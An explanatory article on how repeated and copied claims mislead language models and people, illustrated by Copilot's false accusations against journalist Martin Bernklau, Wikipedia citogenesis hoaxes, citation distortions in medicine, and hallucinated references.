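# How the volume of coverage leads language models to false associations

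## How does a much-repeated claim reach a model's answer?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write by predicting text, much of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot run on them, and many of these chatbots also search the web before they answer. A claim that appears on many web pages can therefore reach a model repeatedly, both during training and when someone asks it a question, even if all those pages took the claim from the same source. A model can also produce a false association, an untrue link between two things, when no page states the link but the two often appear together in text.

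In 2024, Copilot falsely associated Martin Bernklau, a journalist in the German city of Tübingen, with crimes. He had reported on trials at the local courts for decades before he began writing a blog about culture. To see how the blog was doing, he typed his name and home town into Copilot. *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, a heise online article citing the public broadcaster SWR, reports that the reply described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau who had confessed in court to abusing children. Other replies said he had escaped from a psychiatric institution and swindled widows. Copilot also gave out his address, telephone number and directions to his home. Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick report in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals* (2024) that Bernklau recognised the crimes: "They were all court cases I wrote about."

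The false answers were hard to remove. The public prosecutor rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint on the ground that no real person had authored the statements. The accusations disappeared after Bavaria's data protection office contacted Microsoft, but *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (The Register, 2024) reports that they returned after three days. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Register that the company had investigated and taken "appropriate and immediate action". Bernklau told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick that by November 2024 Copilot and ChatGPT returned nothing for his name. He thought this was because the companies could not remove the false information from the model. His lawyer had warned that a lawsuit would be slow and expensive, and *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially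 failed.

A Munich court has since taken a stricter view of a comparable product. On 28 May 2026 it held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that linked a publishing house to dubious business practices, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The case was civil, so the ruling does not directly answer the prosecutor's point about who commits a crime when a program writes the accusation.

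Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, gives the usual explanation for Copilot's error in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Bernklau's name appeared near words about abuse, violence and fraud in many articles, so those became the most probable words to follow his name. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. Thorne writes that the articles "must presumably have been included" in the training text, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI, which built the underlying model, has disclosed exactly what that text contained. Nobody has tested the explanation on Copilot itself, which would mean rerunning the system with and without the articles. There is also a rival explanation, but understanding it requires some idea of how these systems work.

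### What a model learns in training

Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable in future. Most of training consists of repeating this over billions of passages. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and ratings of its answers to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant.

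Training penalizes a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is close to zero if that probability was high and large if it was low. Suppose a phrase recurs throughout the training text and token *i* follows it in a share *q*ᵢ of cases. The average penalty is then −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is lowest when *p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ for every token. So if nine out of ten documents finish the sentence "The bridge opened in" with 1890 and one finishes it with 1980, the best-fitting forecast gives 1890 a probability of 90%. This is true even if only one of the nine writers checked the archive and the other eight copied the date.

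Real training is more complicated than the formula. Hardly any sentence recurs often enough for a model to learn its continuation by matching counts, so the model has to generalise across different wordings. The model's prediction also depends on everything earlier in the passage, so it can in principle learn that sentences continue one way in an encyclopedia and another way on a gossip forum. Developers also filter the text before training. The formula gives the direction of repetition's effect, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

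A model's trained-in knowledge is whatever it can state after training without being given any documents. This knowledge is spread across the weights, with no list of the pages that contributed to it, and it doesn't change after training ends. It is also uneven. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) observes that models do well on people who appear often in the training text, such as Richard Nixon, but may invent things about others. ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 generated the false claim that Lemley, one of the paper's authors, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets.

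### What happens when the system searches first

Copilot drew on both its training and documents it retrieved. It used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first searches for documents and then gives them to a language model to use in its answer.

1. The system turns the user's question into a search query, or several.
2. It looks the query up in an index, a store of pages that an automatic crawler gathered beforehand. A page that is missing from the index cannot affect the answer.
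3. A ranking program puts the matching pages in order. In Bing, Microsoft's search engine, relevance, quality and credibility, and freshness weigh heavily.
4. The system keeps the top few pages, or passages from them, and drops the rest.
5. It puts their text into the context, which is everything the model has before it when it answers: the question, the conversation so far, the operator's instructions and the retrieved documents.
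6. The model writes its answer one token at a time, exactly as in training, except that each forecast now depends on the retrieved text as well.

Microsoft's description of Copilot from February 2024 matches this outline, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model. Its current description (Microsoft, 2026) adds a first step, in which Copilot determines whether a request needs material from the web. In both versions, the model can depart from what the search found. Microsoft warned in 2024 that answers may contain information that is in none of the sources, and in 2026 that an answer may misrepresent even a high-quality page. An answer with links under it can therefore mix retrieved text, knowledge from training and invented claims, and the links do not show which is which.

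Another possible explanation of the Bernklau case is that Copilot fetched a few of his court reports when he asked and misread them. He had entered his name and his town, and a court report with his byline matches both. German newspapers usually leave defendants unnamed or shorten their surnames, so Bernklau's may well have been the only full name on the page.

Some details fit this explanation better than the usual one. In a German television report, of which alugha has published a transcript, Bernklau reads out a second answer that describes him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker. Since he cannot be both 37 and 54, the two ages seem to belong to different defendants, each copied unchanged from a separate article. Bernklau also told The Register that when he tested the name of a criminal judge in Tübingen, Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator in a sexual abuse case that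 the judge had decided a few weeks before. A ruling that recent can hardly have been in the model's training text, so the details almost certainly came from search. The judge's case also suggests that a few articles, or even one, may be enough to produce the error without decades of coverage.

Copilot's answer changed after SWR's report. *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, published in The Decoder, describes a test shortly after that report in which a writer asked Copilot who Bernklau was. It replied, on the basis of the report, that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. Thorne's article for Nieman Lab describes a similar reply as an automatic response that Microsoft had engineered. That may be right, but Perplexity, a search chatbot from a different company, gave much the same answer in The Decoder's test, so ordinary retrieval of fresh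 news coverage could also have produced Copilot's reply. Copilot's citations don't show which explanation is correct. The links beneath its answer in that test included videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, and only the fourth link led to anything by Bernklau.

This doesn't prove that search caused the original accusations, and both search and the model's weights may have contributed. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged. ChatGPT once falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how companies respond to AI incidents, records that ChatGPT later began searching current news articles for information. Searching puts better text in the model's context but doesn't change its weights, so the model could still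 make the same false claim when it answers without searching.

### Where volume can act

Volume, the number of documents that state or mention a claim, can have an effect at three points along this path. One is the training text, where each additional document adds more predictions that the model is trained to get right.

A much-repeated claim can also reach the answer through search results. The system keeps only a few pages, and a claim that fills much of the index has a good chance of filling those places. Suppose that 50 pages match a query, 40 of them carry a false claim, and the ranking takes no account of which ones do. On average, four of the top five pages will carry the claim. In about 31% of cases all five will, leaving the model with no sign that anyone disagrees. Real rankings do distinguish between pages, and a good one may move the ten better pages to the top. But on some subjects,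 known as data voids, hardly any reliable pages exist.

Finally, repetition can matter when the model reads the retrieved documents. Given four texts that support a claim and one that disputes it, the model might favor the claim because more texts support it. It might instead weigh who wrote the texts, or rely on what it learned in training. The design of RAG doesn't determine which. Unlike in training, no formula gives even the direction of the effect, because the outcome depends on how the model's training as a whole shaped its use of documents.

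### Associations and assertions

Heavy coverage can repeat an association or an assertion. An association forms when two things often appear together, while an assertion is a statement that one is true of the other. Many news articles mention both "Martin Bernklau" and "child abuse", which creates an association, but no newspaper asserted that he had abused anyone.

An association between a name and a crime doesn't specify the person's role. A trial involves a defendant, a victim, a judge, lawyers and a reporter, and all of their names appear alongside the crime. To turn these associations into a statement, a model has to assign roles, and Copilot assigned them wrongly. It did so in harmless matters as well. Bernklau told The Register that it had found a play about the mass murderer Fritz Haarmann on his culture blog and named Bernklau as the play's author. *Where's the Liability in Harmful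 AI Speech?* makes the general point that a model can produce a false accusation without having trained on any single problematic text.

The user's question can also supply an association. In the Munich case, according to TCI Law, Google's summaries appeared for queries that included words such as "scam". Someone who searches for a firm's name with that word has paired the two before the system retrieves any pages.

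False assertions are a different problem, and in one respect a harder one, because a model that repeats a false statement found on forty pages has read those pages correctly. More accurate reading would have prevented the error about Bernklau, but it doesn't help when the pages themselves contain the false claim. Tracing the claim to its source does help.

### Copies and independent sources

Suppose someone posts anonymously on a forum that inspectors have closed a hotel's kitchen because of rats. A month later, a search for the hotel returns five pages that all report the closure.

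| Page | Where its writer got the claim | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gossip blog | the forum post | quotation |
| Local news site | the gossip blog | rewritten |
| News aggregator | the local news site | word for word |
| Travel guide | the news site and the aggregator | one line in a list |
| Question-and-answer page | the travel guide | rewritten |

All five are copies, including the three that reworded the claim, because each took it from an earlier document. An independent source is one that established the claim for itself, and none of the five did. The forum post behind them is the one possible independent source, but only if its writer saw the notice on the kitchen door rather than making the story up. The travel guide's two sources both lead back to that post, although citing them makes the guide look like the most careful of the five.

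A sixth page, by a reporter who phoned the inspectors and had the closure confirmed, adds no more to the volume of coverage than each of the others did. But it is stronger evidence than the other five together, because repeated reports support a claim only to the extent that they are independent of one another.

Distinguishing the sixth page from the rest requires knowing the claim's lineage, the record of which document took it from which. Web pages seldom give this record in full. The news site may mention the blog, the aggregator may cut that line to save space, and the question-and-answer page may name no source. A program that compares wording would match the aggregator with the news site but could easily miss the others. If a search system places all six pages in a model's context, the model has six texts about rats in a kitchen and perhaps one sentence about a telephone call in the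 reporter's article.

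## When is repetition a reason to believe something?

A reporter who phones the inspectors adds more evidence about a hotel's kitchen than five pages that copy one another. We can calculate how much more with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If adding copies raises a language model's confidence by more than the rule allows, the model is treating repetition itself as evidence.

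The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and reports are right 65% of the time, the figure *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used to test models against exact probabilities. A report in the claim's favor then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. One such report raises the odds from 1 to 1.86, a probability of 65%. If *k* such reports agree and their writers investigated separately, the odds become 1.86 to the power *k*.

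| Reports that agree | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all the others copy the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 86% | 65% |
| 5 | 96% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 65% |

The last column stays at 65% because its copyist repeats every report, true or false. Once the first report exists, the copy is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A copy is evidence only to the extent that its writer checks the claim. For example, if an editor reprints 90% of true reports and 60% of false ones, a reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability from 65% to about 74%.

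Whether sources are independent matters a great deal when they disagree. Suppose four pages support a claim, one denies it, and all five are equally reliable. If the pages are independent, the denial cancels one supporting report, leaving three, and the probability that the claim is true is 86%. If the four supporting pages share one origin, they count as a single report, which the denial cancels, and the probability is 50%.

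The starting probability matters too. Before any evidence comes in, a given person is very unlikely to have committed a serious crime. If the probability starts at 1%, ten independent reports raise it to 83%, while ten copies of one report raise it only to just under 2%.

### Sources that partly depend on each other

Many real sources are neither fully independent nor pure copies. Two journalists may write their own articles after the same press conference, and if the spokesperson gave a wrong figure, both articles will contain it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what such sources are worth together. The case they studied most closely is one in which sources estimate a number, such as the size of a crowd, and their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If the errors all have the same variance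 σ² and every pair of them has correlation ρ, then *k* sources are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent estimates gives an error variance of σ²/*n*, while averaging *k* correlated ones gives σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula. With ρ = 0 the sources are worth their full number, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one, however many there are.

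Ten sources whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.3 carry as much information as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. Ninety more raise that only to about 3.26, and no number of sources can raise it past 1/ρ, which is 3.33. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper limits as "remarkably low". The limit exists because each source's error has two parts. One part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², is unique to that source and averages out as the number of sources grows. The other, with variance ρσ², is the same for every source, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The variance that remains equals that of an average of 1/ρ independent sources.

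Yes-or-no claims follow the same pattern with slightly different numbers. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports when each is right 65% of the time and the correlation between their being right is 0.3. The formula for normal errors gives 1.88. Counting each source once, which is exactly right for pure copies, would therefore discard some evidence here. The designer of an experiment sets the correlation, but someone has to estimate it for a set of web pages, usually without knowing where the pages got their information.

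### When the search selects the evidence

Even independent reports can mislead if they reached the reader because of what they claim. Someone who searches for the hotel's name together with "rats" will get pages about the hotel and rats. If all ten top results mention rats, that is only weak evidence that the hotel has them, since pages that don't mention rats had little chance of appearing.

A search of a hotel's reviews for "rats" returns only the reviews that mention them. To interpret the count, the reader also needs to know how many reviews could have mentioned rats but didn't. Forty complaints are alarming if fifty guests wrote reviews, but if 5,000 did, the forty could be mistakes or complaints about a different hotel.

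Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people correct for this kind of selection. Each participant had to estimate an unknown average. The participant and five computer players each received one clue, a number between 50 and 150. Players with clues above 100 joined a high group, and those with clues below 100 joined a low group. Participants then saw mainly the clues of players in their own group. They knew the grouping rule, so someone in the high group could work out that the missing clues averaged 70.

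In one round, the participant had a clue of 130 and saw three others of 130, 150 and 110. Those four clues average 130, but including the two missing clues of 70 each lowers the average to 110, and the true answer was 106. Enke found that participants tended either to correct fully for the clues they couldn't see or, in many cases, to give exactly the answer that comes from ignoring them. Most participants corrected fully once a prompt drew their attention to the missing players, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle.

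### Why counting answers often works

A neutral question avoids part of the selection problem. For example, a search for the year a bridge opened doesn't favor pages that give 1890 over pages that give 1980, so the number of pages for each year is some evidence about which is right.

Frequency is a good guide to such questions because writers working separately seldom make the same mistake when many wrong answers are possible. Suppose an event is equally likely to have happened in any of thirteen years. Writers who research it separately find the right year 40% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other twelve. If two writers give the same year, it has an 84% chance of being correct, and if three do, the chance is 98%.

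Early question-answering systems exploited this redundancy. Eric Brill and colleagues built one of them, AskMSR, at Microsoft Research in the early 2000s. It turned a question into fragments of a likely answer, searched the web for them and favored the phrases that appeared most often in the results. It didn't need to analyze any one page in much depth, because the web was so large that somebody had usually stated the answer in simple words.

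The rule of thumb fails when wrong answers coincide too. Sources may repeat the same error because they copied it or because they share a common misconception. Many people would independently name Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example. A company can also pay for a hundred pages that praise the same product. And if sources are wrong more often than right on a yes-or-no question, their agreement on a claim should count against it. When reports are right only 40% of the time, three independent ones in favor of a claim lower its probability from 50% to 23%.

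### How people judge repeated claims

People don't follow Bayes' rule closely either. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues asked participants to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and tested them again two and four weeks later on a mixture of old and new statements. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts, participants rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Fazio and colleagues reported in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that knowing the correct answer doesn't prevent it.

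Repetition makes people rate statements as truer, but the effect is fairly small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. It found no sign that rewording a statement weakens the effect, although few of the experiments had tried it. The effect fell to 0.10 when people had to judge whether a statement was true on first reading it, and reversed to −0.18 when the first encounter came with a cue that the statement was false. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

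The first few repetitions of a claim add the most to how true it seems. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, found that perceived truth rises logarithmically over up to 27 repetitions, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, confirmed in 1,000 people that repetition increases perceived truth, and found a similar pattern in GPT-3, an early language model.

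The people in these experiments may not be making a mistake. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which giving repeated statements more credence improves accuracy, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. Intuitively, a generally reliable source is unlikely to make the same error twice. The model predicts a weaker effect where most statements are false, and an experiment with 4,947 people supported this prediction, as most participants in the mostly false condition showed no illusory truth effect.

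Ye and colleagues found no link between the share of true statements and the size of the effect. However, they compared studies that differed in many other ways, and their estimate was imprecise, so the direct experiment is better evidence. In any case, this defense of repetition doesn't apply to web pages that copy a claim faithfully, because they also copy the original error.

Most of these experiments barely address who is making the claim. Other researchers have tested whether people allow for overlap between their sources of information. Economists call the failure to do so correlation neglect. In *Belief formation under signal correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2024) asked laboratory participants to estimate an unknown number from several signals, some of them correlated. Participants consistently neglected the correlation and also misjudged how much the signals varied. Models that combine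 the two errors predict that people will give strongly correlated signals too much weight.

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) studied the same problem with invented news articles about Japan's economy. They divided 240 people into three equal groups. One group read four articles predicting that the economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one predicting the opposite. Another group read five articles with the same arguments, but the four optimistic ones all cited one expert. The third read one article on each side.

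Readers who saw four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident in the economy, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the third group. Readers who saw one optimistic expert cited four times were 13 points more confident than the third group, even though they too had heard from only one expert on each side. They did well at picking out from a list the experts they had read about, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition.

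These readers may have assumed that four journalists wouldn't all rely on a bad expert, in which case each article would carry a little evidence, like the careful editor's reprints. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing the journalists with students, who could not have verified the claims. The gains were 12 points with different sources and 11 with a single one. This result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a reader might still think the students had all picked the most convincing source they could find.

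Some people also see nothing wrong with a shared source. In a further experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources would be more believable than articles that shared one. The rest saw no difference or preferred the shared source. Even among those who favored different sources, a single repeated expert raised confidence by 14 points, compared with 20 for different experts. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real one.

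People did discount copies when the claim was about something a witness could see. In the last experiment, the articles reported that a bear had appeared on a school campus. Articles quoting several witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while several articles quoting a single witness raised it by only 4. So the illusion doesn't come from blindly counting articles. It may be easier to see what extra witnesses add to a bear sighting than what a second economist adds to a forecast.

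Later results are mixed. An online atlas kept by FORRT, an open-research network, lists one replication of Yousif and colleagues, a student project that failed to reproduce the original finding. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a follow-up in which Saoirse Connor Desai reduced the illusion. People gave independent sources more weight, but only when the materials strongly emphasized their independence. Alister and colleagues later ran a study using mock social media posts, in which only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent experts to a single repeated one.

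Most of this work showed people only three or four supporting reports. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) tested up to ten. Participants first saw one post in favor of genetically modified crops and one against, then three batches of three more posts in favor, and rated their confidence after each batch. Some participants saw a different expert cited in every favorable post, while others saw the same expert cited each time. After the first batch, confidence had risen by similar amounts in both groups. It then kept rising among participants who saw different experts but leveled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment, in which the repeated posts opposed the crops, had similar results.

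## How does one unsupported claim come to look like many sources?

Readers in the experiments by Yousif and colleagues could see that several articles quoted the same economist. A shared source is usually harder to spot on the web, because writers often take a claim from another page without naming it. Sometimes the first page then cites those writers as evidence for the claim, which is called circular sourcing. On Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit, this typically happens in four steps.

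1. Someone adds a sentence that has no source.
2. A journalist in a hurry looks up the subject and repeats the sentence without mentioning Wikipedia.
3. A reader questions the sentence. An editor searches for support, finds the newspaper article and adds it as a citation.
4. Other writers see a claim with a reference and repeat it, which creates more references.

Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in a November 2011 strip of the same name in his web comic, *xkcd*. The word is a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. In Munroe's invented example, a Wikipedia user writes that Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key as a student.

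Only the first person in this sequence needs to be dishonest, or any more careless than someone rushing to meet a deadline. The editor in the third step does what Wikipedia asks by finding a published source. But the newspaper article is only a copy, so citing it adds almost no evidence. A reader can detect the copying from the dates, because the article is newer than the sentence it supposedly supports.

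### Three Wikipedia cases

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He and his brother had mistaken coatis at the Iguaçu Falls in Brazil for aardvarks, which live in Africa, so as a private joke he wrote that the coati was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. About a year later he found the name on hundreds of websites. In June 2010 several British newspapers used it in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain, and two books from university presses later used it too. The Wikipedia article later cited one of the newspapers that had repeated the name. Eric Randall exposed the joke in The New Yorker in May 2014, and an editor then removed the name.

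Unlike most false claims, such as one about who invented the toaster, a made-up nickname becomes true if enough people use it. By 2014 some people really did call the coati a Brazilian aardvark.

The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* (2022) traces that hoax to a university lecture on 6 February 2012. The lecturer warned students not to use Wikipedia as a source and said a friend had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex replaced the friend's name with that of Alan MacMasters, who was sitting next to him, and set the invention in Edinburgh in 1893. The Daily Mirror soon listed MacMasters's toaster among the great British inventions. In February 2013, Alex created a Wikipedia article about the supposed inventor, illustrated with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian.

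Alex kept adding details, and journalists and others kept repeating them. "I would cite them, and they would become fact," he told the BBC. More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website named MacMasters as the inventor. In 2018 the Bank of England included him on a list of 989 eligible candidates for the new £50 note.

For nine years, the article's references made no one suspicious. The hoax lasted until July 2022, when a 15-year-old named Adam thought the photograph looked edited and posted his doubts on Reddit, though he didn't yet suspect that the inventor was fictional. Members of Wikipediocracy, a forum that scrutinizes Wikipedia, shared his post, and within a day Wikipedia's editors had nominated the article for deletion.

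Even someone who knows the truth can find it hard to correct such an error. In 2009 a Wikipedia editor gave 1991 as the release year of a Casio watch, the F-91W, and the BBC repeated the date in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the right year was 1989, but the wrong date was difficult to remove because the BBC is usually reliable. Editors were able to restore the correct year only after KSNV, a television station in Las Vegas, used the watch as an example of citogenesis in 2019, which gave them a news report to cite.

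People could reconstruct these cases because Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit. Most websites publish no such record, so a similar loop among blogs and news sites would be much harder to trace. The known cases are only those that someone happened to check, so they don't show how common circular sourcing is.

### A citation network without new evidence

Scientific papers cite their sources, so readers should be able to trace a claim back to an experiment. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, tried to do this for one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers thought that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibers.

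Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched 766 papers and found 242 that made statements about the belief. He drew a network with a point for each paper and an arrow for each citation that backed up such a statement. Of the network's 675 citations up to October 2007, 636 supported the belief, 21 were critical of it and 18 were neutral.

He also counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Paths multiply much faster than citations. Suppose ten papers each cite the same two reviews, and each review cites the same four experiments. That makes 28 citations, but 80 paths from the ten papers to an experiment. If ten newer papers each cite all of the first ten, they add 100 citations and 800 more such paths, but no new experiments.

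In Greenberg's network, supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive citation paths increased 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. The difference shows how little chance a reader who followed references had of arriving at the critical results. It doesn't measure persuasion, because no reader follows 220,553 paths.

The experimental evidence was much more evenly divided. Greenberg compared ten papers that reported data from muscle tissue. Four supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. They also didn't report how many fibers were affected. The other six papers weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven. A typical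 tissue sample contains thousands of fibers.

Greenberg identified three ways in which citation had given the belief its authority.

**Citation bias** means ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. The group that wrote the four supportive papers also wrote two of the critical ones, so loyalty to a laboratory doesn't explain the difference. One of those two never received another citation from the group, although the group made 104 citations about β amyloid to other experimental papers.

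**Amplification** means supporting a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. One review article lay on 63% of all citation paths, and four reviews by a single research group together lay on 95%, compared with 8% for four randomly chosen papers.

**Invention** means creating a fact through citation. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations used to support claims about this order of events were to papers that did not address it. Another study found neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and found the precursor in only a few fibers of the other two. Three later papers cited that study as confirmation of the belief, and over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive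 citation paths.

The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention.

Some of this could happen without bad faith. Researchers who find a protein can write about it repeatedly, while those who fail to find it usually have little to add. Greenberg found only one case in which researchers who had published critical data cited those data again. Other researchers may not have known about the negative results, since no review article mentioned them.

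Greenberg altered the network on a computer to test whether bias against critical papers was enough to explain the belief's authority. Wherever a paper made a supportive claim, he added citations to comparable critical work available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities by the same mathematical measure that had identified the supportive ones.

This doesn't prove that the belief was false, because Greenberg studied how researchers cited the evidence and did no experiments on muscle. He also chose a single belief. Deciding whether a sentence supports that belief takes judgment, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. The study shows how a literature can make a disputed claim look settled, but not how often this happens.

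### Five sentences about opioids

A cascade can also begin with a real observation that later writers stretch. In January 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. They had examined the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one narcotic and found four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter contained no data on people who took opioids at home for months to treat chronic pain.

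*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters from the same journal, published around the same time, had a median of 11 citations. Citations of the 1980 letter rose considerably after 1995, when the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market. Of the 608 citing articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that its patients were in hospital.

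Porter and Jick did conclude that addiction was rare in the patients they studied, so not all 439 are misquotations. The 80.8% that left out the hospital setting matter more, because without it the finding seems to apply to anyone with pain. Some writers went much further, including one quoted by CBS News who described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction".

Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that the letter had helped manufacturers persuade doctors. This is plausible, but a count of citations can't show how much they changed prescribing. Supportive citations had become much less common by 2017.

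Another example from the literature on opioids is "pseudoaddiction", the idea that patients who seek more opioids may have undertreated pain instead of addiction. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea from 1989, when it was introduced, to 2014. Only 18 added to it or questioned it, with anecdotes or theory, and none tested it empirically.

Unlike the newspapers that copied Wikipedia, the articles on the 1980 letter named their source, so anyone could have checked the claim by reading the letter's five sentences. But the articles left out the conditions under which the finding held.

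### A nonsense phrase in the training text

Language models can repeat errors like these and add new ones. "Vegetative electron microscopy", for instance, is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. According to Gizmodo's summary of their account, software that digitized two papers from the 1950s mistakenly joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

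The phrase reappeared in papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a mistranslation from Persian, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044*. The intended term was probably *scanning* electron microscopy, a common technique whose name looks almost identical in written Persian. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in another paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum where scientists criticize published work. By early 2025, a search found nearly two dozen articles that used it, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The publisher Elsevier defended the use of the phrase in one of them.

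Tests described in the AI Incident Database found that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, all now old models, could reproduce the phrase. The models are usually thought to have learned it from the badly scanned pages and then passed it to researchers who used them for writing, but how they learned it is less certain. The database describes contaminated training data only as a possible cause, and Snoswell and colleagues note that OpenAI and many other developers won't disclose exactly what their models trained on.

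The papers from 2017 and 2019 appeared before chatbots were in common use, so chatbots can't be the source of the phrase in them. The phrase in a later paper might have come from a language model, a bad translation or an earlier paper, and the printed words would be the same in each case. Few papers were involved. If the models did learn the phrase from a small number of documents, the lack of competing text may have mattered more than volume, because hardly any text continues "vegetative electron" any other way.

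### Invented references that spread

A language model can also create the original unsupported claim. When people ask for references, models sometimes cite a nonexistent paper with a plausible title and name real researchers as its authors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such references among 111 million from 2.5 million papers. They searched large databases for each cited title and counted those they couldn't find. Some genuine references are also missing from the results because of typing errors or obscure publishers, so the team used the rate of missing titles from before language models as a baseline and attributed the increase to AI.

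By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly hosts social science. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections in the study would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025. The method doesn't identify which references are invented, and anything else that made titles harder to match would inflate the estimate. But invented references were more common in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI writing, which supports AI writing as the explanation.

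Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

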